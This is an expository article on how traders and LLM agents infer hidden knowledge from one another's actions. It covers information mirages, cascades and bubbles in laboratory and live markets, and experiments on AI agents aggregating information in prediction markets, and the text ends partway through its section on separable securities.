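# Spurious consensus when AI agents infer hidden knowledge from one another's actions

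## How the actions of others carry information, and how a group can be misled

Spurious consensus is confident agreement in a group that goes beyond what the members' combined evidence supports. It can arise wherever people or computer programs see what others do but not why they do it. A trader who sees a run of buy orders will often assume that somebody has private information, and is often right. But traders can be misled when nobody has any, or when several people act on one person's information and an onlooker counts each of them as a separate source. Economists have studied how traders learn from one another in laboratory markets since at least the early 1980s. Researchers now run similar experiments with AI systems, which have begun to trade for real customers.

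### Two purchases and what they are worth

Suppose that A, B and C trade a ticket that pays $100 if a company wins a contract and nothing if it loses. The company has an even chance of winning, so the ticket is worth $50 before any news. This is its fundamental value, which is what an asset is worth based on the payments it will make, ignoring any resale price. All three traders see every order, but not what the others have read. A buys a ticket, then B buys one. C has heard nothing about the contract. How much should C now be willing to pay?

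It depends on why A and B bought. Say that each of them received a separate tip, and that such tips point the right way 70% of the time. A tip of this kind is a private signal, a piece of evidence that one agent has and the others cannot see. C cannot read the tips but can work backwards from the purchases with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence:

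posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are C's odds before the purchases, here 1 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the purchase if the company wins, divided by the probability of seeing it if the company loses. For a buyer who follows a 70% tip, that is 70/30, or about 2.3. If two tips err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply, giving about 5.4. C's posterior odds are therefore 5.4 to 1 that the company wins, a probability of 84%, so a ticket is worth $84 on average.

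The same two purchases can carry less information, depending on why A and B made them. If B had no tip and bought only because A did, B would have bought whether or not the company was going to win. B's purchase then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence, so C should stop at 70%. If A and B both bought on a whim, C should stay at 50%.

C may also not know whether anyone received a tip, a condition called event uncertainty. Suppose it is equally likely that A and B both had tips or that neither did, and that without tips they buy or sell at random. Two purchases in a row then have a probability of 0.37 if the company wins (half of 0.49 plus half of 0.25) and 0.17 if it loses (half of 0.09 plus half of 0.25). The ratio is about 2.2, so C estimates a roughly 69% chance that the company wins.

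So the same two orders can justify a price of $84, $70, $69 or $50. A trader who always assumes separate tips will overpay in every case but one. If C buys, a fourth trader will see three purchases and may count them as three separate tips.

### When learning from prices works

Learning from trades can still be sensible. Economists have two standard predictions about how much traders learn this way, and the predictions differ enough for an experiment to distinguish them.

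*Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a certificate that will pay 50, 240 or 490 with equal chances, for an average of 260. Suppose that a few traders, the insiders, have learned that it will pay only 50, while the others know only the odds. Under the prior-information prediction, every trader combines the public odds with any private evidence and infers nothing from the price. The outsiders therefore still value the certificate at 260, the insiders sell to them, and the price stays near 260.

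The rational-expectations prediction is that outsiders do draw conclusions from the price. They wonder why anyone is so keen to sell at 260, or they remember what the certificate paid the last time the price sagged like this. They lower their own bids, and the price settles at 50, as if everyone had the insiders' knowledge. (When the true payment is 490, the insiders themselves will bid the price up towards 490 under either prediction, provided they have enough cash. Bad news is the sharper test in this example.)

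The benchmark experiment is Plott and Sunder's *Efficiency of Experimental Security Markets with Insider Information* (1982). Participants traded a security whose return depended on a randomly drawn state. Some of them, three to six per market according to Choo's lecture slides *Asset Market Experiments*, knew the state before trading opened. The other traders did not know who these insiders were. After participants had repeated the same market conditions, the rational-expectations prediction was fairly accurate. Prices moved immediately to near the predicted level, and efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that traders earned, approached 100%. The insiders made almost exactly the same profits as everyone else. Insiders profit by trading at prices that do not yet reflect what they know, so their lack of advantage suggests that the other traders inferred the state very quickly.

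The same people remained insiders for the life of each market, so outsiders might have learned to watch particular traders instead of the price. *Price-Conveyed Information vs. Observed Insider Behavior* (Banks, 1985) repeated one of the markets with different insiders in each period. Prices behaved the same way, but the evidence that outsiders had learned which price went with which state was less conclusive. The price result therefore seems better supported than the usual explanation that outsiders learn to infer the state from the price.

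### Four ways to end up with a bad price

In the 1982 markets, a few people knew the whole answer. Finding the answer is harder when each trader knows only part of it. Information aggregation is the process by which trades or votes combine scattered private signals into one accurate price or answer. It fails most plainly when the group has the evidence but the price does not reflect it.

If the certificate that pays 50, 240 or 490 will in fact pay 50, half the traders know that it will not pay 240, and the other half know that it will not pay 490. Together they have enough information to identify the payment, but no trader has enough alone. A "not 240" trader values the certificate at 270, the average of 50 and 490. A "not 490" trader values it at 145. Anyone who knew that it would not pay 50 would value it at 365. Under rational expectations, the traders notice that nobody is bidding between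 270 and 365, conclude that nobody holds the "not 50" clue, and work out that the payment must be 50. This is a difficult inference because it depends on noticing bids that nobody made. If the traders ignore the missing bids, the prior-information prediction is a price of 270, more than five times the true value. The same prediction gives 365 whether the true payment is 240 or 490, so even a careful observer could not tell from that price which it was.

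Plott and Sunder (1988) ran three series of markets with scattered clues like these, using a double auction, in which any trader can publicly post or accept offers at any time. Prices converged on the rational-expectations level in the series where payoffs were identical for all traders and in the series with a separate security for each possible state. In the remaining series, where a single security paid different traders different amounts, the market failed to combine the clues.

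Later writers often cited the successes as proof that markets aggregate information. Corgnet and colleagues then tried to replicate the two successful series in a preregistered experiment with 144 students and four times as much data, but the replication failed. By their calculation, even a reader who began confident that markets of these designs aggregate information should now think it very unlikely. They also tested a new design that combined identical payoffs with a separate security for each state, as most real prediction markets do. The rational-expectations prediction did very well in that design, so market design evidently matters a great deal. The broader record is also mixed. Page and Siemroth analyzed 664 experimental markets and found that prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of what traders knew privately, as reported in the literature review of Galanis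 (2026), *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*.

An information mirage is nearly the opposite problem. Traders have no inside information to combine, yet the price moves as if insiders were trading. The economists French and Roll, whom Choo quotes, imagined a morning when the first ten orders are all sales by chance. Other traders reasonably suspect bad news and sell. The price drops, which prompts more traders to sell, and soon the market is in a convincing slump with no news behind it. Camerer and Weigelt later looked for such episodes in the laboratory.

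In an information cascade, each agent sees a line of earlier choices and copies them regardless of its own private signal. This can be rational. *Herding, Momentum, and Reversal in China's A-Share Market* (2026) traces the idea to models by Banerjee and by Bikhchandani and colleagues, in which the earlier actions are informative enough to outweigh a single private signal. But later agents learn nothing about the copier's private signal from its choice, because the choice would have been the same with any signal and so has a likelihood ratio of 1.

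A bubble is a sustained rise of an asset's price well above its fundamental value, and it needs no hidden information. Every trader may know exactly what the asset will pay and still offer more, hoping to sell it to somebody else at a higher price. Traders in a bubble base their bids on beliefs about other people's future bids, rather than on beliefs about other people's evidence as they do in a mirage.

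| Outcome | What the agents know | What they infer from others | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed aggregation | Fragments that together point to the right value | Too little | The price misses what the pooled evidence supports |
| Information mirage | Only the public odds, and not whether anyone knows more | That chance trades came from insiders | The price moves with no evidence behind it |
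| Information cascade | One private signal each, plus the earlier choices | That the earlier choices outweigh their own signal | Later signals never show up in anyone's choice, so an early mistake can last |
| Bubble | Possibly everything, including the fundamental value | That others will pay more later | The price climbs far above value and usually falls |

From outside, all four can look like a market that has settled on the wrong number, but they need different remedies, some of which conflict. Traders in a failed aggregation should usually read more into one another's actions, while traders in a mirage should read less. Telling traders to ignore the crowd would have stopped the slump in French and Roll's story, but it would also have kept the outsiders of 1982 from learning anything from the price.

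The cases are hard to tell apart outside a laboratory because nobody has a list of who knew what, and the true value is seldom available. Experimenters, by contrast, can assign the private signals and set the payoff themselves. Agreement can also arise without copying. *Herding, Momentum, and Reversal in China's A-Share Market* points out that investors who face the same constraints or see the same public news may all make the same trade, and that a common response to real news is not a mistake.

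### What changes when the traders are AI agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text. An LLM agent uses such a model to read a description of a situation and choose actions, such as trades or votes. It may also search for information or call other software to place an order. The agent faces the same inference problem as C. It has its own evidence, sees some of what others did, and has to decide how much weight to give their actions.

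An agent can observe others in several ways. In the markets of Galanis, AI agents watch a price move as other agents buy and sell. Elsewhere, an agent sees its peers' votes or the text of their arguments. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, gave agents a running count of how many others had recommended a song. Each format leaves something out. A count of 400 recommendations does not show how many came from agents reacting to an already high count. Text can include reasons, which a price cannot, but five messages may all repeat one source.

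This variety may partly explain why early findings on herding (following others' choices against one's own private signal) conflict. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, and cites Federal Reserve experiments in which LLM agents herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. Hashemi and colleagues found populations of LLM agents generally far more susceptible than people. A trading decision with a private signal and a song recommendation with a popularity count are quite different tasks, so both results could be right.

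The question became practical in 2026. In May, the American brokerage Robinhood let customers connect their own AI agents to its trading platform. By 29 September, according to Robinhood (2026), more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and the agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day, including uses other than trades. That day, the company also announced agents inside its own app for eligible US customers. By default, customers must approve each trade, but they can switch this requirement off. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that the brokerages eToro and Public and the crypto exchange Coinbase also let users connect agents.

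Roberts asked what would happen if such agents began to confer and moved together into or out of an asset. They would not need to confer to move together, because they can all watch the same prices. Robinhood has also announced optional data feeds for its agents, including one from Nasdaq on the sentiment and positioning of other investors and another that picks out stocks from social media chatter.

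## Markets that react to inside information nobody has

A feed of other investors' positions is useful only if some of those investors know something, and in an information mirage none of them do. Like the slump French and Roll imagined, a mirage begins by chance, for example with a few purchases in a row. An onlooker suspects that insiders are buying and buys too. Other traders can't tell that this purchase was only a reaction, so they take it as further evidence of inside information.

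Some of these people have reasoned badly and some have not. A small example with numbers separates them.

### Three purchases in a row

Suppose that an asset pays either 10 or 20, with equal chances, so it is worth 15 before trading opens. There is a 50% chance that the market contains insiders who know the payment. Without insiders, each order is as likely to be a purchase as a sale. With insiders, 80% of orders are purchases if the asset will pay 20, and 20% are purchases if it will pay 10. (The figures are not 100% and 0% because uninformed people are trading too.)

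The first three orders are all purchases. An onlooker with no tip can list the possible cases and multiply the probability of each by the probability that it would produce three purchases.

| Case | Chance beforehand | Chance of three purchases | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No insiders | 0.50 | 0.5³ = 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Insiders, asset pays 20 | 0.25 | 0.8³ = 0.512 | 0.1280 |
| Insiders, asset pays 10 | 0.25 | 0.2³ = 0.008 | 0.0020 |

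The products add up to 0.1925. The asset always pays 20 in the second case and does so half the time in the first, so the probability that it pays 20 is (0.1280 + 0.03125) / 0.1925, or about 83%. The onlooker's valuation rises from 15 to about 18.3.

That is a big move for three orders, but it is correct, because the asset is worth 18.3 on average across many markets that open this way. About two thirds of those markets contain insiders, and the asset in them is worth 19.8, while in the rest it is still worth 15. A market without insiders opens with three purchases one time in eight, and just as often with three sales, which would push a correct valuation down to 11.7. So a quarter of markets without insiders will at first mislead even a trader who makes no mistakes.

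This is bad luck, and better reasoning will not remove it. *Chasing Noise* (Mendel and Shleifer, 2010) models traders in this position, who are rational but uninformed and occasionally chase noise as if it were information. Their trades amplify the original disturbance, so a small group that trades for reasons unrelated to value can move the price by more than its size would suggest.

### Counting reactions as evidence

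Suppose the next six orders are also purchases, all from onlookers who bought because of the first three. Like B's purchase of a ticket because A had bought one, these orders add no evidence, so the correct valuation stays at 18.3, with a 68% chance that insiders are present. A trader who mistakenly treats all nine purchases as independent will arrive at a valuation of 19.9 and be 97% sure that insiders are present.

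The reactive purchases also displace orders that could have corrected the mistake. If the onlookers had held back, the next six orders might have been three random purchases and three random sales. The correct valuation would then have dropped to 16.7, and the probability of insiders to 35%. A long, balanced run of orders is good evidence that nobody has inside information, but traders will not see one if they all rush to buy after the first three orders.

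Orders in a real market are usually anonymous, so it is hard to tell which purchases were reactions to other trades. The economist Grossman, whom Choo quotes, wrote in 1989 that a slump of this kind would be called a panic only "ex-post", after the reasons for the first sales had become clear.

### Four mirages in 47 periods

Choo traces the interest in mirages to the puzzle of why asset prices move much more while markets are open than while they are closed. News alone might explain this, but so might traders overreacting to one another. In *Information Mirages in Experimental Asset Markets*, Camerer and Weigelt (1991) looked for such overreaction in a laboratory, where they could be certain there was no news.

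The asset's value depended on whether the state was good or bad, and the participants knew the odds of each. In half of the trading periods some traders learned the state, and in the other half nobody did. The uninformed traders never knew which kind of period they were in, which the previous section called event uncertainty. Plott and Sunder's uninformed traders always knew that insiders were present, so they only had to work out what the insiders knew.

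Camerer and Weigelt observed four clear mirages in 47 periods without insiders (about 9%), all early in a session. In later periods traders learned to detect insiders from evidence other than the price, such as the speed of trading, and any mirage that formed was temporary.

The worked example suggests why speed was so useful. In it, a single purchase raises the valuation to 16.5 but leaves the probability that insiders are present at 50%, because purchases are equally common with and without them. Only a lopsided run of orders raises that probability, and such runs also occur by chance. If insiders trade faster than other people, the pace of orders gives traders a separate way to tell whether anyone has inside information.

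Camerer and Weigelt suggested that mirages might explain why asset prices seem too volatile. Their experiments offer only modest support for this, because mirages did occur but were rare, and the traders learned to avoid them.

### Nine in twenty, and a different way to trade

Morone and Nuzzo (2015) found much higher rates in a later experiment with a similar design, reported in *Market Efficiency, Trading Institutions and Information Mirages*. They also tested whether the trading rules made a difference by comparing the double auction with a call market, which collects sealed orders and clears them together at one price.

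In a call market, buyers state the most they will pay and sellers the least they will accept, and a computer finds the price where supply meets demand. Suppose buyers want two units at up to 17, three at up to 15 and two at up to 13, while sellers offer two units at 11, two at 15 and three at 16. The price is 15, and four units are sold. Traders can't see one another's orders until the call is over.

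The asset paid either 10 or 20, decided by a coin flip. Most sessions had nine traders, each of whom started with 200 units of experimental money and ten units of the asset. Before each period, a computer decided with equal chances whether five of the nine would learn the payment or nobody would. (Two sessions had seven or eight traders, with four potential insiders.) Everyone knew these odds, and uninformed traders received the same message whether or not others were informed. Double-auction periods lasted five minutes, and call-market periods consisted of four one-minute calls.

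Morone and Nuzzo counted a period as a mirage if it met three conditions:

- There were no insiders.
- The median price was closer to 10 or to 20 than to 15.
- The mean squared error of the prices, which is the average of their squared distances from a benchmark, was smaller when measured from that same 10 or 20 than from 15.

The third condition holds whenever the average price is closer to 10 or 20 than to 15. This is because the mean squared error for any benchmark equals the variance of the prices plus the squared distance from the average price to the benchmark, and the variance is the same for every benchmark. In effect, the test requires both the median and the average price to be above 17.5, or both to be below 12.5.

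Morone and Nuzzo describe this method as very stringent. It does exclude brief price spikes, which will not shift the median of a whole period. But it does not distinguish bad reasoning from bad luck. In the worked example, two chance purchases raise the correct valuation to just over 17.5, and a third raises it to 18.3. If a group of flawless reasoners saw such an opening and then few further orders, its prices could meet all three conditions.

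By this test, the double auction produced 9 mirages in 20 periods without insiders, and the call market produced 2 in 9. Six of the double-auction mirages were false alarms about bad news, with prices near 10. Risk aversion may explain some of those low prices, because a trader who dislikes risk will pay less than 15 for an even chance of 10 or 20. Both call-market mirages falsely indicated good news.

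Four more double-auction periods met all three conditions, but Morone and Nuzzo left them out because the trading did not resemble trading with insiders. In three, prices stayed near a mirage level for most of the period and returned to 15 only towards the end. In the fourth, prices fluctuated between 10 and 15 until the close, which Morone and Nuzzo attributed to strong risk aversion. Leaving out the fourth seems reasonable, but the other three look rather like mirages that the traders eventually saw through.

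Excluding the four periods weakens the evidence for a difference between the two sets of rules. If mirages were equally likely under both, a gap at least this large in favor of the call market would still appear about 23% of the time. With the four periods included, the double auction has 13 mirages in 20 periods, and that chance falls to about 4%. Both calculations make the evidence look stronger than it is because they treat every period as a separate experiment, although the same people traded throughout a session and there were only four double-auction sessions and two call-market sessions.

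In periods without insiders, average price volatility was also lower in the call market, at 0.44 compared with 1.86 in the double auction. Some of this difference is mechanical, since a call combines many orders into one price while a double auction produces a new price for every trade. But even among the periods in which prices stayed nearest to 15, call-market prices were closer to it than double-auction prices.

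### What the call market loses

When insiders were present, the double auction did better.

| Outcome | Double auction | Call market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mirages in periods without insiders | 9 of 20 | 2 of 9 |
| Price converged on 10 when insiders knew it would pay 10 | 12 of 16 | 2 of 5 |
| Price converged on 20 when insiders knew it would pay 20 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Uninformed traders' share of the asset after good news | 35.8% | 19.4% |
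| Insiders' profit as a share of uninformed traders' profit (median) | 104% | 106% |

Uninformed traders made up about four ninths of the market, so if they had worked out that the asset would pay 20, they would have wanted it as much as the insiders did and might have ended up with roughly 44% of it. They came much closer to that share in the double auction than in the call market. Morone and Nuzzo call the difference statistically significant, but they report a p-value of 0.29, which would not normally qualify and may be a misprint. The difference in insiders' profits was not significant. The case that real information spreads more slowly in a call market also rests on small samples.

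Earlier comparisons reviewed by Morone and Nuzzo give it some support. Smith and colleagues found in 1982 that prices converged faster and more reliably in a double auction. Friedman, in 1993, found the two about equally good at reflecting information. Theissen, in 2000, found that opening prices in a call market were closer to the asset's value but that the market underreacted to later news.

One plausible explanation is that traders in the double auction had five minutes in which they could respond to each order within seconds, while traders in the call market had four chances to act and saw the results only after each one. A rule that limits how quickly people can react will slow the spread of genuine news as well as false alarms.

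It may also matter when traders see the price. In a call market, a trader has to choose an order before seeing the price, and so should work out in advance what a price of, say, 18 would imply about what others know. Many people find this kind of contingent reasoning hard. *Learning from unrealized versus realized*, an experiment in which participants trade on a private signal and on what the price reveals, identifies failures of such reasoning as a possible cause of slow adjustment in call markets.

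### Why the two rates differ

The rate was 9% in one double auction and 45% in another, a wide gap given how similar the designs look. In both, insiders were present half of the time and made up about half of the market when they were. Small samples do not easily explain the gap, since 4 in 47 fits a true rate of about 2% to 20%, while 9 in 20 fits one of about 23% to 68%. However, these ranges again assume independent periods, and one or two excitable groups could account for a good part of Morone and Nuzzo's nine periods.

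Different counting rules probably contributed. Camerer and Weigelt reported "clear" mirages and described the later ones as temporary. Morone and Nuzzo applied a fixed threshold halfway between 15 and the mirage price, so a mirage that faded late in a period could still count, unless they removed it by hand.

Traders' experience is the other likely reason for the gap. If traders see mirages mainly in their first few periods, the overall rate falls as experimenters run more periods. Morone and Nuzzo's double-auction groups had ten or twelve paid periods each, of which about five had no insiders, so traders had little time to learn what trading looks like when nobody has inside information. Applying the same test to each period in both sets of price records would show how much of the gap remains.

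### A false alarm that passes between assets

A mirage can also start with real news about something else. In Noussair and Xu's *Information mirages and financial contagion in an asset market experiment* (2015), participants traded two assets at once. In each round, a shock hit one of them. It affected either that asset alone or both, and in half of the rounds some traders knew which. According to an earlier version, *Information Mirages and Financial Contagion in Asset Market Experiment* (2014), the shock lowered the first asset's value, and in rounds with insiders, half of the traders were insiders.

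Suppose the first asset has just lost value and somebody sells the second for an unrelated reason. The other traders infer that the seller knows the shock affects both, so they sell too. The second asset's price falls although nobody has learned anything about it. Economists call the spread of a price fall from one market to another contagion, and here it can happen even if the shock doesn't affect the second asset's value.

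Prices readily reflected insiders' information when insiders were present, but mirages were common when there were none. Noussair and Xu also found that some unprofitable decisions by individual traders seemed to come from a dislike of complicated gambles. A fall in the second asset's price could therefore come partly from reluctance to hold it, as well as from mistaken beliefs about what others knew.

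### When the possibility of an insider is enough

Oechssler, Schmidt and Schnedler (2007), in *On the Ingredients for Bubble Formation*, varied whether traders had any reason to suspect an insider. Ten people traded five assets over rounds of ten short "days". At the end of a round, each asset paid a base amount between 50 and 90. One of the five, chosen at random, paid an extra 80, and another paid an extra 40, so an asset was worth 94 on average.

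In the first group of sessions, nobody received a tip. In the second, one trader had a 50% chance each round of learning which asset carried one of the extras. The third group had the same chance of a tip, and its traders could also use an open chat.

In this design, good news about one asset is bad news about the rest. If a trader knows that the red asset carries the extra 80, red is worth 150 and each of the other four is worth only 80, so the average is still 94. No inside information, real or imagined, can justify a high price for all five together. Bad luck alone might raise the price of red, but it should lower the others. Morone and Nuzzo's test could not separate bad luck from other causes of high prices.

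Oechssler and colleagues counted a bubble when the average price of the five assets stayed more than 10% above 94 for at least three days in a row. Bubbles formed in 4 of 18 rounds when nobody could have a tip and in 10 of 18 when one trader might have one. With chat added, they formed in only 3 of 18.

They also counted mirages in single assets, defined as three or more days of prices closer to 110 than to 94 with no information to justify them. (An asset is worth 110 to someone who knows it carries the extra 40.) There were 23 mirages without chat and 8 with it.

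Traders sometimes used the chat to point out that prices were too high. This surprised the researchers, who had followed an idea of the economist Robert Shiller and expected messages to spread exciting stories and make bubbles worse. In one round, after traders had correctly identified the asset with the extra 80, one of them remarked that the other assets must therefore be worth less. No bubble formed in that round or in the rest of the session. Among the rounds with chat, those without a bubble averaged 108 messages, compared with 54 in those with one. This is only a correlation, and the researchers regard their examples of helpful messages as anecdotal.

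Mirages became more common as traders gained experience, rising from 7 in the first round to 10 in the second and 14 in the third across the sessions with and without chat. The researchers offer a sensible reason why Camerer and Weigelt's traders learned and theirs did not. When several insiders share a tip, each has to trade quickly before the others take the profit, and outsiders can learn to recognize the rush. A single insider can wait. Insiders in this experiment traded early and late in a round but not very aggressively, so outsiders had no obvious burst of activity to look for. The assets with extras also changed from round to round.

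Traders' forecasts suggest that mistaken inference was not the only cause of the bubbles. In an earlier version of the paper, *Asset Bubbles without Dividends* (2007), the average forecast of the assets' final payout was close to 94 even in rounds with a market bubble, but forecasts of the end-of-day price were much higher. Many traders seem to have known that the assets were overpriced and hoped to sell before the price fell. The possibility of an insider may have mattered partly because it gave them a reason to expect others to keep buying.

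Even so, final prices in these markets did a poor job of separating real tips from imaginary ones. When somebody knew that an asset carried the extra 80, its median final price was 140, fairly close to its value of 150. When somebody knew that it carried the extra 40, the median was 95, well below its value of 110, although there were only four such cases. When nobody had inside information, the median was 98.

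### Calm prices that mean nothing

Steady prices can also be misleading. Shachat and Srinivasan (2011), in *Informational price cascades and non-aggregation of asymmetric information in experimental asset markets*, found steady prices that had no relation to value.

Eight traders exchanged an asset that would pay one Singapore dollar or nothing, with equal chances. They traded for nine periods, and a new clue arrived before each period after the first. Each clue had a two-in-three chance of being right. If *k* is the number of good clues minus the number of bad ones, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the asset pays a dollar as 1 / (1 + 2⁻ᵏ). With three more good clues than bad ones, the asset is therefore worth about 89 cents.

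In one version of the experiment, everyone saw every clue. In another, each clue went to a single trader, and the traders took turns. With private clues, prices in a session quickly settled at one level and seldom moved far from it. That level differed from session to session and had zero correlation with the value the clues implied. It persisted even when the experimenters reset everyone's holdings and began again with a new asset and new clues.

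Shachat and Srinivasan call this an "informational price cascade". Some traders did change their holdings in line with their clues, and earned more by doing so, so they were not simply copying one another. The holder of a new clue took part in one of the next two trades 44% of the time. But the other traders could not tell which trades these were, because people without a new clue kept trading too.

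Showing each clue to two traders made no difference. When four of the eight saw it, prices began to reflect the clues, but only partly. Noise hid real information in these markets, which is the opposite of a mirage, where traders read information into noise.

### Random bets in live markets

All of these experiments involved small groups in a laboratory, mostly students. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger test on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events. Its roughly 10,000 active users played mainly for reputation and for winnings they could donate to charity. In each of 817 markets, the researchers chose at random whether to place a bet that raised the estimated probability by 5 percentage points, place one that lowered it by 5 points, or do nothing. Their bets therefore carried no information about the events.

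The three groups of markets still differed after 60 days, whereas they would soon have looked alike if other traders had ignored the bets or fully corrected them. The researchers collected hourly prices for the first 30 days and a final reading at 60. Other traders pushed prices partway back, fairly quickly in the first week and more slowly after that.

The way Manifold sets prices makes this result harder to interpret. A program called an automated market maker holds a reserve of *yes* shares, which pay out if the event happens, and a reserve of *no* shares, which pay out if it doesn't. The price of a *yes* share is the *no* reserve divided by the sum of the two reserves. After each purchase, the program adjusts the reserves so that their product stays the same. If it starts with 100 of each, the price is 50%. A bet of about 10.6 units of currency then buys about 20 *yes* shares, which leaves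 roughly 90 *yes* and 111 *no* shares in reserve and raises the price to 55%.

That price then stays at 55% until somebody trades. It could remain there because other traders took the bet as a sign of inside knowledge, as in a mirage, or because few of them were paying attention. Even a trader who disagrees may not move it all the way back, since a cautious person limits how much they risk on one event. Rasooly and Rozzi's model includes learning from the price as one reason for lasting effects. Their experiment clearly shows that uninformative trades can have a lasting effect on prices in a live market, but it gives less direct evidence about what the other traders believed.

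The differences between markets fit the learning explanation reasonably well. Prices recovered more fully where there were more traders, more activity, or a matching market on another website. Traders can check a price against the second estimate in a matching market, much as Camerer and Weigelt's participants could use the speed of trading as a check. But busier markets also have more people to correct a price, regardless of what those people infer from it.

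A follow-up used markets in a currency that users could exchange for US dollars. Prices again moved back towards their old levels, but the average price stayed higher throughout in markets with a *yes* bet than in markets with a *no* bet. The authors suspect that the modest size of their bets helped, because a 5-point shift leaves the price at a believable probability and a much larger one might not have persuaded anybody.

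Camerer had placed similar bets on randomly chosen horses at racetracks in 1998, and the effects seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. But he canceled the bets after about 12 minutes, while Rasooly and Rozzi left theirs in place. Races are also frequent and similar, so regular bettors may largely agree on the right odds and have less reason to learn from a stranger's bet.

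## Whether AI traders can work out what others know

Almost all the traders in these experiments were human. Galanis ran the fullest test of LLM agents at the same task, using 4,076 small prediction markets in January and April 2026. Each agent had part of the evidence and knew what kind of evidence the others had. To get the price right, it had to work out the others' actual evidence from their trades.

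### How the market turns a belief into a price

Three agents trade *yes* and *no* shares on whether a company's next quarterly profit will exceed 1 million. Each agent starts with £1,000, and each share on the right answer pays £1. The agents take turns in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds, so each agent trades once, twice or three times.

As on Manifold, they trade with a program. This one uses a different formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule. If traders have bought *y* *yes* shares and *n* *no* shares in total, then

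price of *yes* = e^(y/100) / (e^(y/100) + e^(n/100))

*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) explains how market scoring rules work. An ordinary scoring rule pays a forecaster more the closer their stated probability is to the outcome. In the market version, anyone can replace the current forecast with a new one if they pay off the previous forecaster, so nobody has to wait for a buyer or seller. The sponsor's cost depends only on the first and last forecasts, so in these markets it is at most £69 when the opening price is 0.50.

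A trader who moves the price from *p* to *r* gains 100 × ln(r/p) pounds if the answer is yes and 100 × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) pounds if it is no. When *r* is higher than *p*, the second amount is negative, so the trader loses money if the answer is no. Suppose the price is 0.50 and the trader thinks yes is 75% likely. The expected profit is £8 from moving the price to 0.60, £13 from moving it to 0.75, and £4 from moving it to 0.90. In general, for a trader who believes yes has probability *q*, the expected profit peaks where q/r = (1 − q)/(1 − r), which is true only when *r* equals *q*. A short-sighted trader, who cares only about the current round, therefore moves the price exactly to their own belief, and everyone else can read that belief from the price.

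Some agents failed to do this. In a transcript that Galanis published, an agent with a belief of 0.75 bought 534 *yes* shares and pushed the price from 0.50 to above 0.99. It wrongly wrote that this price was "still below my true belief". The purchase had an expected loss of about £65.

The prompt may have contributed to this. It listed the price after buying 1, 5, 10 or 20 shares, or roughly a quarter, half, three quarters or all of what the agent could afford. Buying 20 shares raises the price from 0.50 to 0.55, whereas buying a quarter of the maximum raises it to about 0.94. The best purchase was 110 shares, which lies between those two options. Agents could choose any number, but they had to calculate this one themselves.

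### Four puzzles

The answer depends on three facts: whether sales exceed 1 million in country A, in country B and in country C. Each has an independent 50% chance of being true. All the agents know the rule that connects the facts to the answer and which trader has learned which facts.

| Case | The answer is yes if | Facts that are true | What each trader knows | Correct price after traders 1, 2 and 3 |
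| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | At least two facts are true | A, B and C | One fact | 0.75, 1, 1 |
| Medium | All three are true | A and B | One fact | 0.25, 0.5, 0 |
| Hard | All three are true | A, B and C | One fact | 0.25, 0.5, 1 |
| Very Hard | Exactly two are true | A, B and C | Two facts | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

In the Easy case, trader 1 knows that A is true. The answer will be yes unless B and C are both false, so trader 1 moves the price to 0.75. Trader 1 would have moved it to 0.25 if A were false, so trader 2 can tell that A is true. Trader 2 also knows that B is true, so the answer must be yes. Trader 2 moves the price to 1, and trader 3 has no reason to change it.

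In the Medium case, the last trader, trader 3, knows that C is false, so the answer must be no whatever the others know. In the Hard case, trader 3 knows only that C is true and has to work out from the earlier prices whether A and B are both true. Each of those prices would have been 0 if the trader who set it had known that a fact was false.

In the Very Hard case, trader 1 knows B and C, trader 2 knows A and C, and trader 3 knows A and B. The correct reasoning goes like this:

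1. Trader 1 knows that B and C are true, so the answer is yes only if A is false. The price goes to 0.5. If B and C had both been false, trader 1 would have known that the answer was no and moved the price to 0. Everyone can now tell that at least one of B and C is true.
2. Trader 2 knows that A and C are true but not whether B is, and leaves the price at 0.5. If C had been false, trader 2 would have worked out from trader 1's price that B was true. Trader 2 would then have known the answer and moved the price to 1 (or to 0 if A had been false too). The unchanged price therefore reveals that C is true.
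3. Trader 3 already knows that A and B are true. With C, that makes three true facts, so the answer is no and the price goes to 0.

This resembles the inference in Corgnet and colleagues' certificate example, where traders had to notice the absence of bids. When the opening price is 0.50, traders 1 and 2 should both do nothing. Trader 3 then has to draw a firm conclusion from the lack of trades, even though there would also be no trades if the other two were confused.

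Galanis based the Very Hard case on a well-known puzzle about dirty faces, or muddy children. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) uses such puzzles to test whether language models track other people's knowledge or match familiar patterns. In its two-child example, each child sees only the other's face, and both hear that at least one of them is muddy. If one child immediately knows that its face is muddy, the other can conclude that its own face is clean, because the first child would have been unsure if it had seen a muddy face. The models in Galanis's experiment could describe the puzzle fairly accurately when asked about it separately, but their written explanations suggest that none recognized it while trading.

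### Why theory predicts success in all four

A market can settle on the wrong price even when its traders together know the right one. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, gives an example that amounts to two people who each see one of two tossed coins. A security pays 1 if the coins match and −1 if they don't. Whichever side each person sees, a match is still 50% likely, so both value the security at 0. Neither learns anything from the other's valuation, however many times they announce it.

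A security is separable if the market can never get stuck in this way. It is non-separable if, for some starting beliefs and some price *v*, every trader, in every state those beliefs allow, expects the security to be worth *v*, although its true value is different in at least one of those states. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) note in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* that a security can switch between separable and non-separable when traders' information changes. In the coin example, letting one person see both coins would make the security separable.

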